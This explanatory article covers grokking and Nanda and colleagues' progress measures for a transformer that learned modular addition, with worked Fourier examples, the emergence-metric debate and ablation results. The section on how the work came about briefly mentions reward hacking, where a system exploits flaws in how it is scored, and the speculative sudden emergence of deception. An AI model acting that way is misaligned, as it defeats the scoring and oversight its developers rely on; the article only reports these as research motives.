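# Progress measures for grokking and the use of mechanistic interpretability to track training

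## Grokking, modular addition and the network studied

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training data early, fails on held-out data for a long time, and then generalizes, often abruptly. Researchers at OpenAI named the pattern in January 2022. A year later, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that had grokked modular addition. They worked out how it calculated its answers and used this to define progress measures, which are quantities that change during training well before test scores do. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to determine what computation a network carries out by studying its internal numbers.

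### Training and its scores

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that uses adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them slightly at every step to improve the network's answers on a fixed set of examples, the training data. Researchers also test the network on examples it was not trained on, the held-out (or test) data, because a network can do well on the training data just by storing the answers. A network has overfitted if it does well on the training data but badly on the test data, and it has generalized if it does well on both.

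For each question, the networks discussed here produce a score, called a logit, for every possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer has the highest logit. Loss, here cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p over the questions, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. With 113 possible answers, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. A probability of 99% on the right answer gives a loss of about 0.01. A probability of one in a million gives a loss of about 13.8, so a confidently wrong network has a much higher loss than one that spreads its probability evenly.

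Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. Even at 100% accuracy, training can always lower it further, because larger logits make correct answers more certain. Nanda and colleagues point out that people often misdescribe grokking as generalization after the loss has reached zero.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it back up. Weight decay is a form of regularization, which is any method that steers training towards simpler solutions.

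### Grokking as first reported

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the blanks in tables. Each table gave the results of an operation on two symbols, such as division mod 97, where the numbers wrap round after 96 much as the hours wrap round after 12. The symbols had no digits or other clues to their meaning, so the network could learn what they meant only from the equations they appeared in.

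In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy changed very little until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Held-out loss rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, then fell.

For that run, the team switched off weight decay and allowed ten times the usual number of steps, to show how late generalization can begin. In other experiments, they found that the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When they trained on 25–30% of a table that combines rearrangements of five objects, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and held-out curves tended to rise together, with little delay. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most of the other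 adjustments they tried. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y mod 97, the networks never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Researchers discovered grokking by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team member in charge of a run went on vacation and forgot to stop it. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left experiments running for days rather than hours. The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein coined the word "grok" for an understanding so thorough that the observer merges with the thing observed.

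Later work found grokking in more settings and showed that it depends on the training conditions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it had first appeared. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand tiny models and found that grokking occurs only when model size, weight decay and the amount of data are all about right. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between the time a network needs to memorize and the time it needs to generalize, and uses measured learning times to predict the model size at which grokking begins.

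Researchers are still studying what determines the length of the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes the question as unresolved before offering its own theory. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) studies it in a model simple enough to solve analytically, where grokking can occur without any weight decay. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition did not grok without some form of regularization, but that finding does not apply to grokking in general.

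### Addition on a clock, and waves

Addition mod 12 works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13 and 13 − 12 = 1. Any other number P can replace the 12, with the positions on the dial numbered from 0 to P−1. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 mod 113, because 150 − 113 = 37.

Waves suit this kind of arithmetic because they repeat too. If the hand of a dial with P marks moves forward kx marks for each number x, it makes k full turns as x runs from 0 to P. The horizontal and vertical positions of its tip are cos(2πkx/P) and sin(2πkx/P), the two waves of frequency k. Adding P to x adds k full turns, which bring the hand back to the same position, so with P = 113 every such wave has the same value at 150 as at 37.

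Any list of P numbers can be written in exactly one way as a sum of such waves plus a constant. The discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the list contains. The table below shows this calculation for two lists with P = 5. List A is 5.00, 3.62, 1.38, 1.38, 3.62. List B is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

| Wave | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Amount in A | Amount in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
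| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Cosine, k = 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Sine, k = 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Cosine, k = 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Sine, k = 2 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.95 | 0.95 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.24 |

The amount of a wave in a list is 2/5 of the sum of the five products found by multiplying the list by the wave at each position. For the constant, the fraction is 1/5. For list A and the first cosine, the products add up to 5, so the amount is 2. The method works because multiplying any two different waves in the table position by position gives products that add up to zero.

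List A looks more irregular than list B, but it needs only a constant and one wave, while B needs all five rows. A list like A, with few non-zero amounts, is sparse in the Fourier sense. This sparsity makes the transform useful for inspecting a network. One can record the value of some internal quantity for every input number and apply the transform. If a few waves account for nearly all of the result, the quantity is periodic, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

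For P = 113, the Fourier components are a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies, 113 in all. Frequencies above 56 only repeat these waves, some with their signs flipped. A quantity that depends on two inputs, a and b, fills a 113 × 113 grid instead of a list. The two-dimensional Fourier transform writes this grid as a weighted sum of products, each of one component in a and one component in b.

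### The mainline model

Nanda and colleagues trained many networks on modular addition and analysed one, the mainline model, in most detail. This one-layer transformer adds two numbers, a and b, mod 113. Its input has three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and it gives its answer at the equals sign.

1. Each number enters as a row of 113 digits, all of them 0 except for a single 1 that marks which number it is. The embedding matrix, W_E, converts this into a vector of 128 numbers. In effect W_E is a look-up table with one column per input number. The network then adds a learned vector that marks the token's position.
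2. Four attention heads bring information from a and b to the equals sign. Each head calculates how much weight to give each token and adds a mixture in those proportions to the vector at the equals sign. No other step moves information between tokens.
3. A further matrix feeds the resulting vector to 512 neurons. Each neuron applies a rule called ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one alone.
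4. The matrix W_out turns the 512 neuron values back into 128 numbers, and the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns those into 113 logits, one for each possible answer.

Only linear operations come between W_out and W_U, so the two can be multiplied into a single matrix, the neuron-to-logit map W_L = W_U W_out. It has a row for each answer and a column for each neuron. Much of the later analysis uses W_L to work out the network's method.

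A skip connection also carries the vector from before the neurons straight to the output. Nanda and colleagues tested whether it mattered using ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation to see what depends on it. When they set the skip connection's contribution to zero, accuracy did not change and the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. The loss nearly quadrupled but was still so small that they felt they could ignore the connection. Zeroing the attention heads, by contrast, raised the loss to 24.3, several times the loss from giving every answer equal probability.

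The training set contains 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, or roughly 3,830, and the test set contains all the rest. Every training step uses the whole training set at once ("full batch"), so a step is the same as an epoch, one pass through the data. The optimizer, which sets how far each weight moves, is AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Together these two settings remove a thousandth of every weight at each step. Acting alone, this decay would halve a weight in about 700 steps, and training lasts for 40,000.

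Training accuracy soon reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbs to nearly 100%. The same happened from five random starting points. Before the climb, the test loss is higher than it would be if the network gave every answer equal probability. Nanda explained in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP that training only requires the network to be right on the training pairs, so nothing stops it from giving high probability to wrong answers on the others.

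Whether the network groks depends on the share of pairs used for training, here 30%. When Nanda and colleagues varied that share, networks trained on 30–50% of the pairs grokked, those trained on 60% or more generalized at once, and those trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) write that the original run went on to epoch 50,000. They cut it short because of a small second change near epoch 43,000, which they could not explain and did not think central to the first change.

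### How the work came about

Nanda began the project as an independent researcher after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. Tom Lieberum had found that grokking still occurs in a one-layer transformer without some of the standard parts, and had noticed that its internal values were strikingly periodic. Nanda told AXRP he thought it should be possible to reverse-engineer a network this small. He studied the weights for a week and a half before he saw the network's method, which uses the waves described above, and took another week or two to refine his account.

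Nanda and Lieberum published the result in August 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. They write that Nanda started the project because he was on holiday and fascinated by the puzzle, and that the safety argument came later. The argument is that if abilities tend to emerge suddenly, a dangerous one such as deception might appear without a weaker version first to serve as a warning. They describe this as highly speculative.

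Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt then joined for the full paper. Chan and Smith examined networks with different random initializations and architectures, and Steinhardt suggested framing the work around progress measures. Nanda and colleagues presented the paper in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which listed it as a top 25% paper.

The paper gives a broader motive than the post. Networks sometimes gain new abilities abruptly as they grow or train for longer, and some of these abilities are unwanted. Its example is a 2022 finding by Pan and colleagues that making a model as little as 30% larger can cause reward hacking, where the system exploits flaws in the way its designers score it. Grokking offered a case of abrupt change small enough to inspect completely, though it is unclear whether it can represent the larger cases. The computer scientist Mikhail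 Belkin told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything else networks now do.

For thousands of epochs, the mainline model gets every training pair right and most test pairs wrong, and neither score indicates that this will change. Yet training adjusts the weights at every step, which raises the question of what is happening inside the network while the scores barely change.

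## What makes a number a progress measure

Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced the term "progress measure" in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They studied a simpler task than modular addition, on which networks also seem to learn nothing for a long time and then suddenly learn the task.

### A task with no partial credit

In the sparse parity task, each input is a random string of n bits, written as +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn from labelled examples which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of bits.

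The task is hard because a nearly correct guess does no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose the label is the product of bits 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses bits 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the guess by the label cancels bits 1 and 2, since any bit times itself is 1, and leaves bit 3 times bit 4. That product is +1 for half of all inputs, so the guess matches the label half the time, which is no better than chance. Only the exact set does better. About k log n examples contain enough information to identify a set of k bits out of n, but a learner that relies on noisy averages over the data, as training by small weight changes does, needs on the order of n^k of those averages.

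Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task, from single neurons to transformers. In their main experiments they drew new examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorize. With most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. When they reused a small training set instead, the networks grokked.

The timing of the runs is evidence against the idea that training searches at random until it finds the right set, which would leave no progress to measure during the plateau. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but in a million runs of one set-up, none succeeded near the start. Runs that began from the same weights also took similar lengths of time, even when they saw different examples.

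The team's explanation is that each training step pushes slightly harder, on average, on the weights of the relevant bits than on the others. They call the difference a Fourier gap because the sizes of the two pushes are Fourier coefficients of a function of the bits. For a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), which is on the order of one part in 50 for n = 50 and k = 3. A gap this small is easy to miss in a single small batch of examples, but its effect accumulates over many training steps.

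They proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the task this way when k is even and the weights have a particular kind of random initialization. The proof requires on the order of n^k examples per step, enough to reveal the relevant bits in a single step, so it does not explain the plateau. A separate theorem explains the plateau for an idealized network that splits the input into k equal blocks, each containing one relevant bit. The network takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums.

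If training follows the exact average gradient, only the k relevant weights in this network move, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With k = 3 and every weight starting at 1, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w², so w = 1/(1 − t) at time t. The table shows the result for three blocks of 100 bits.

| Time t | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 49.97% |
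| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled but the error has barely changed, because each relevant weight is still small next to the combined effect of the 99 others in its block, which is typically about 10. In this example, the error stays above 49% for about two-thirds of the run. By the theorem, this share approaches 100% as the blocks get larger, provided k is at least 3.

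For ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. A weight on an irrelevant bit drifts at random, so its distance from its starting value grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A weight on a relevant bit also gets a steady push, whose total effect grows in proportion to the number of steps and eventually exceeds the drift. The measure rose during the plateau in a way clearly different from random drift. The loss began to fall only when the relevant weights had outgrown all the others.

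### Five properties

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the current state of training that helps to predict the time remaining until success. They point out that this definition is very broad. If a program tries every possible set of bits in a fixed order, the number of steps so far is a progress measure. Only processes with no memory, such as rolling a die until it shows a six, lack one. The definition suited their purpose, which was to rule out a memoryless search.

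Nanda and colleagues also want metrics that "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition", their term for the abrupt change, and that vary more smoothly than it does. Other authors have used "progress measure" differently. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes progress measures as quantities that vary more smoothly than loss or accuracy and so give an earlier signal. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define one as a number that varies continuously as a mechanism forms inside a model. They add that researchers usually derive it from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training.

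These definitions combine properties that are easier to assess separately:

1. Smoothness: the number changes gradually where the visible score jumps.
2. Lead: it starts to move some number of training steps before the score does.
3. Causal link: interfering with whatever the number measures changes whether the ability appears, or when.
4. Explanatory content: the number belongs to an account of what the network is computing, so a rise or fall can be interpreted.
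5. Availability: a researcher can calculate it during the run, without the final network or the answers to held-out questions.

A number can have some of these properties without the others. The step count is smooth, available and rises before the ability appears, but it would rise the same way in a network that never learned the task. An early signal is therefore useful only if it behaves differently in runs where the ability never appears; otherwise it produces false alarms. This comparison requires runs like those in which Nanda and colleagues trained networks on too little of the addition table to generalize in the time allowed.

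Nanda and colleagues give cross-entropy loss as their example of a smooth number that explains too little. As language models get larger, their loss falls steadily while their scores on many benchmarks jump, and the loss doesn't explain the jumps. It can even hide them. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a model learns many separate skills abruptly but at different times, so the total loss still falls smoothly. In grokking, cross-entropy also doesn't signal generalization in advance. Training loss is already close to zero during the plateau, and test loss, which requires the held-out answers, drops only when the network generalizes.

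The weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights, is better in some ways. Anyone can calculate it at any step, and in the mainline model it falls for thousands of epochs before test loss does. But many different internal changes could shrink the weights, so we can learn little from the norm about what the network is computing. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an intervention that delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average while holding the norm constant, which suggests that the norm is at most part of the cause.

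### A smooth score behind a pass mark

Some sudden changes may come from how researchers score a model. This possibility arose in a debate about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a benchmark on which a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

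Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps result from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is five tokens long (a token is a small piece of text, such as a digit) and the model gets each token right with probability p. If only a perfect answer earns marks, the expected score is about p⁵. This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which is not quite true, but the curves it produces resemble the published ones. If the benchmark above had five-token answers, its scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean p was about 40%, 60% and 96%. The middle step also covers a much smaller increase in model size than the last one, which makes the final jump look steeper.

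Scoring on a multiple-choice question is also all-or-nothing, because the model scores only if it ranks the right option first. The table compares such scores with graded ones. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the square of the probability the model gives to the wrong option, so lower is better.

| Probability of the right token or option | Five-token answer entirely right | Average wrong tokens out of five | Mark on a two-option question | Brier score |
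|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001% | 4.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 3.5 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | 2.8% | 2.55 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.51 | 3.5% | 2.45 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0001 |

When a model's probability of giving the correct answer rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the model barely changes, but its score under a 0.5 threshold goes from 0 to 1. The score for getting all five tokens of an answer right has no single threshold, but it stays under 4% until the probability of getting each token right passes 0.5, and most of its rise comes after that probability reaches 0.70.

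Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The jumps disappeared when they scored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers. With more test questions, every model, including the smaller ones, scored above chance even on the strict metric. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The team also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

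They did not conclude that every jump is an artefact, and later evidence suggests that some are not. Barez and colleagues cite sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, describes otherwise similar models with different random starts that split into two groups.

Grokking looks at first as if it could be an artefact of the metric, since accuracy scores each answer as either right or wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question. Its accuracy could stay at zero throughout if some wrong answer is always slightly more probable. But its test loss would fall from 4.6 to 0.8, so a plot of the loss would show the improvement.

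In the mainline model, by contrast, test loss is continuous but stays worse than that of a uniform guess until shortly before the network generalizes. Replacing accuracy with a continuous score therefore does not remove the sudden change, and a smooth progress measure requires something other than scoring the same answers more leniently. Nanda and colleagues obtained theirs by separating the part of the logits that belongs to the network's final method from the rest. Accuracy may still exaggerate how abrupt the change is because, as Zhao notes, a real change of mechanism and a threshold effect can occur together.

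### The argument for interpretability

Nanda and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept for studying sudden changes by reverse-engineering networks. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Researchers can work out the algorithm that the fully trained network uses.
2. That algorithm identifies quantities they can calculate at every earlier checkpoint.
3. Those quantities change well before test performance does.
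4. They measure something that helps to cause the later change.
5. They can therefore help researchers to understand training and to predict sudden changes in it.

The first two steps are meant to supply explanatory content, which cross-entropy and the weight norm lack, but they also make a measure harder to compute during training. Restricted loss, one of the two measures that Nanda and colleagues built, keeps the waves at the key frequencies, the few that the trained network relies on. Excluded loss, the other measure, removes those waves. The team identified the key frequencies in the finished network, so nobody could have calculated either loss halfway through the run. Knowing the correct rule in advance can remove the need for a finished network. For example, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies both losses to a parity task whose answers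 form a known checkerboard. But researchers watching for an ability that nobody expected are unlikely to have either the rule or a finished network.

Hindsight is less of a problem when the goal is understanding. A researcher can use the final algorithm to decide what to look for in earlier checkpoints, just as a historian can use the outcome of a war to decide which earlier events mattered. But the account of the algorithm has to be right, and a smooth early curve does not guarantee that, because a measure based on a partly mistaken account might still move early if it overlapped with what the network was actually doing.

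The third and fourth steps need different kinds of evidence. Saved checkpoints can show that one curve moves before another, but not that the first change causes the second, because a third factor, such as weight decay, could drive both at different speeds. To test for a cause, researchers have to interfere with the internal change during training and see whether generalization comes later, earlier or not at all.

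The conclusion also makes two claims, and the one about prediction is harder to support. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures are specific to small networks on one task and took a lot of manual work to find. They also say that larger models use more circuits, the parts of a network that carry out identifiable computations. Even if a measure were available during training, forecasting a change in behaviour would require knowing what value the measure must reach before the change happens. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to determine that value in advance.

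## The algorithm the network learned

The argument for interpretability starts from the claim that researchers can work out what a trained network computes. Nanda and colleagues did this for the mainline model and found that it turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and gives the highest logit to the answer whose angle matches the total. They call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm, and the network learned it through training alone.

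### Adding numbers as angles

Take a frequency k and let w stand for 2πk/113, so that the dial hand for a number x stands at angle wx and cos(wx) and sin(wx) locate its tip. The mainline model relies on five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and does the same calculation for each:

1. The embedding matrix turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the position of the hand for a + b, using two identities:
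   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The neuron-to-logit map compares this position with the position for every possible answer c:
   - cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)
4. The same map adds up the results for the five frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

(The paper prints the first identity with cos(wa) twice, a slip for cos(wa) cos(wb).)

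Step 3 produces the cosine of the angle between two hands, one for a + b and one for c. The cosine is 1 if the hands point the same way and less than 1 otherwise. Because 113 is prime, they point the same way only if c equals a + b mod 113. Since a full turn doesn't change where a hand points, the network needs no separate step to subtract 113 from sums of 113 or more.

Most of these steps are easy for a network. Step 1 is a look-up in the embedding matrix, which can store any values, including sines and cosines. In steps 3 and 4, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer c, so the network can store them as weights. Only step 2 is hard, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and no linear operation can do that.

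### A worked sum: 50 + 70

The correct answer for 50 + 70 is 7, because 120 − 113 = 7. At frequency 14, the hand moves 14 marks for each unit. For 50 it moves 700 marks, which is six full turns and 22 marks, or 70.1°. For 70 it moves 980 marks, which is eight full turns and 76 marks, or 242.1°. The remainders add up to 98 marks, or 312.2°, which is also where the hand lands for 7, because 7 × 14 = 98.

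The network uses the positions of the tips, which are (0.341, 0.940) for 50 and (−0.468, −0.884) for 70. The first identity gives 0.341 × (−0.468) − 0.940 × (−0.884), or about 0.67, and the second gives about −0.74. These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°, the angle for 7, so comparing them with the stored position for 7 gives a score of 1.

The answer 15 scores 0.998, almost as well as the right answer. It is 8 away from the right answer, and 8 × 14 = 112 marks, one mark short of a full turn, so the two hands almost coincide. The other frequencies separate the two answers, as the table shows. The table simplifies by giving every frequency equal weight. In the mainline model, the strongest wave is about 1.6 times as strong as the weakest.

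| Frequency | Answer 7 (right) | Answer 8 (off by 1) | Answer 15 (off by 8) | Answer 23 (off by 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| **Total** | **5** | **−1.97** | **1.40** | **2.59** |

The scores depend only on the distance from the right answer, so the same totals apply to every sum. No wrong answer scores higher than the ones 16 away, at 2.59. (For frequency 52 at that distance, Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, but the cosine is −0.65.)

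Every frequency, used alone, has the same weakness as frequency 14 here. For each one, two wrong answers put the hand one mark away from the right position and score 0.998. The right answer still scores highest, but its lead is only 0.0015, and softmax turns small leads into nearly equal probabilities. To reach the mainline model's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with one wave, the network would have to multiply the wave by more than 10,000. With five equal waves, the lead is 2.41 and a multiplier of about 7 is enough. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the penalty is much smaller with several frequencies than with one.

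A theorem in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that, for modulus n, a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough to give the right answer a lead that also grows in proportion to log n. In trained networks, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus increased.

### How the network multiplies

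The mainline model multiplies waves in two places, the attention heads and the neurons. Each head mixes a vector V(a) taken from the first number with a vector V(b) taken from the second. The equals sign receives less than half a percent of the attention, so if the weight on a is A, the weight on b is very nearly 1 − A. The head's output is then

½(V(a) + V(b)) + (A − ½)(V(a) − V(b)).

A itself depends on both numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that in each head, for a single frequency, A − ½ is close to a multiple of cos(wa) − cos(wb) plus a similar term in sines. If V also contains the cosine wave of that frequency, the last part of the output contains (cos(wa) − cos(wb))², which expands to include a multiple of cos(wa) cos(wb).

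Two of the four heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The remaining two share frequency 42 and have nearly identical vectors, but one gives more weight to a exactly when the other gives more weight to b. Their products cancel, so together they just add V(a) + V(b), which contains all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads compensate by amplifying the waves.

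The neurons multiply through the bend in ReLU. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)). When cos(wb) is 1, raising cos(wa) from −1 to 1 raises the output from 0.5 to 2.5. When cos(wb) is −1, the same change raises it only from 0 to 0.5. The effect of a therefore depends on b, as it would in a product. Nanda and Lieberum approximate this neuron as

0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb).

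The approximation is rough. Where the neuron gives 2.5, 0.5 and 0, the formula gives 2.53, 0.28 and −0.25.

Real neurons also contain waves that the algorithm does not need. For the neuron labelled 0, which works at frequency 42, Nanda and Lieberum fitted this formula:

109 − 39(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − 76(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + 36(cos(wa) sin(wb) + sin(wa) cos(wb)) − 10 cos(wa) cos(wb) + 38 sin(wa) sin(wb).

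The term with coefficient 36 is sin(w(a+b)). The last two terms add up to −24 cos(w(a+b)) + 14 cos(w(a−b)), so the neuron mixes waves in a + b with waves in a − b, in a alone and in b alone. The neuron-to-logit map combines many neurons of the same frequency, and almost everything except the waves in a + b cancels out in the logits.

### Evidence from weights and activations

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence that the network works this way. For the first three, they test how well formulas fit the network's internal values, measured by the share of variance explained. This share is 100% if a formula reproduces all of a value's variation across the input pairs, and 0% if it does no better than always predicting the average.

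Sine and cosine waves appear throughout the network. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies are substantially present in the embedding matrix, whereas a matrix without periodic structure would contain similar amounts of all of them. The attention weights and neuron values are also periodic. A two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits has 12,769 components, of which only 20 are large. These are the four products of a sine or cosine in *a* with a sine or cosine in *b*, at each of the five key frequencies.

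This pattern shows that the network works with waves, but not what it does with them. For example, the neurons make no significant use of the embedding's sixth frequency, 31, and Nanda and Lieberum could not explain why it was there.

The second line of evidence comes from the neuron-to-logit map, W_L, where the third step of the algorithm should take place. W_L has 113 rows, so it could combine the neurons in up to 113 independent ways, but it uses about 10, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. An approximation of W_L built from those ten waves differs from the real one by less than 0.55% of its overall size.

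Each of the ten waves has a matching direction in the neuron values, which is a weighted sum of the 512 neurons. If the algorithm is right, this sum should be proportional to cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). The matching wave explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each direction. For frequency 14, the fitted coefficients of cos(wa) cos(wb) and sin(wa) sin(wb) are 44.6 and −43.6, close to the equal and opposite values required by the identity for cos(w(a+b)).

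A weighted sum of the five waves cos(w(a+b−c)) explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, reloaded the public copy of the network and got a similar figure, 96.9%, with a slightly different calculation. They confirmed that the network gets all 12,769 sums right, with a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷.

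Five frequencies are enough to fit the logits with waves in a + b − c, and the neurons carry the cosine and sine of w(a+b) separately for the output map to combine. These findings are stronger evidence than a fit to waves alone, which would prove little. A network could get every sum right by some other method and still have logits that depend only on how far c is from a + b, and any such pattern is a sum of waves if all 56 frequencies are allowed.

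For the third line of evidence, Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron with a formula like the one for neuron 0, made of a constant, waves in a and b, and products of those waves, all at one frequency. The formula explained over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6%. The frequencies also stay separate in the neurons' effect on the logits. For example, the 44 neurons at frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through cos(wc) and sin(wc) at that frequency. The network is therefore largely five small networks running side by side, with their outputs added together.

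Nanda and Lieberum also describe a cluster of neurons that do not fit this picture. These neurons have no particular frequency and always fire, so ReLU leaves their values unchanged. Nanda and Lieberum were unsure what the cluster contributes. The formula can also fit a neuron that computes waves in a − b. The neuron fits therefore show that the network multiplies waves of matching frequency, but only the output map shows that it uses the products to add.

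### Ablations

When a formula explains 95% of the variance, the other 5% could in principle contain what the network needs to get the answers right. For the fourth line of evidence, Nanda and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing or removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
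| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron values | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Give every answer equal probability | 4.73 |

Replacing the 433 neurons with formulas raised the loss by about 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. In the next four rows, removing everything outside the proposed algorithm improved the network's performance, so the unexplained part of the logits had on balance made its performance worse. Removing the ten directions raised the loss above that of a uniform guess, even though over 500 of the 512 dimensions of the neuron values remained.

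Keeping only the key waves shows that they are sufficient for good performance. Removing them shows that the network has no other way to get the answers, such as a second method that uses different signals. The ablations are the strongest of the four lines of evidence because even a close fit cannot establish either point.

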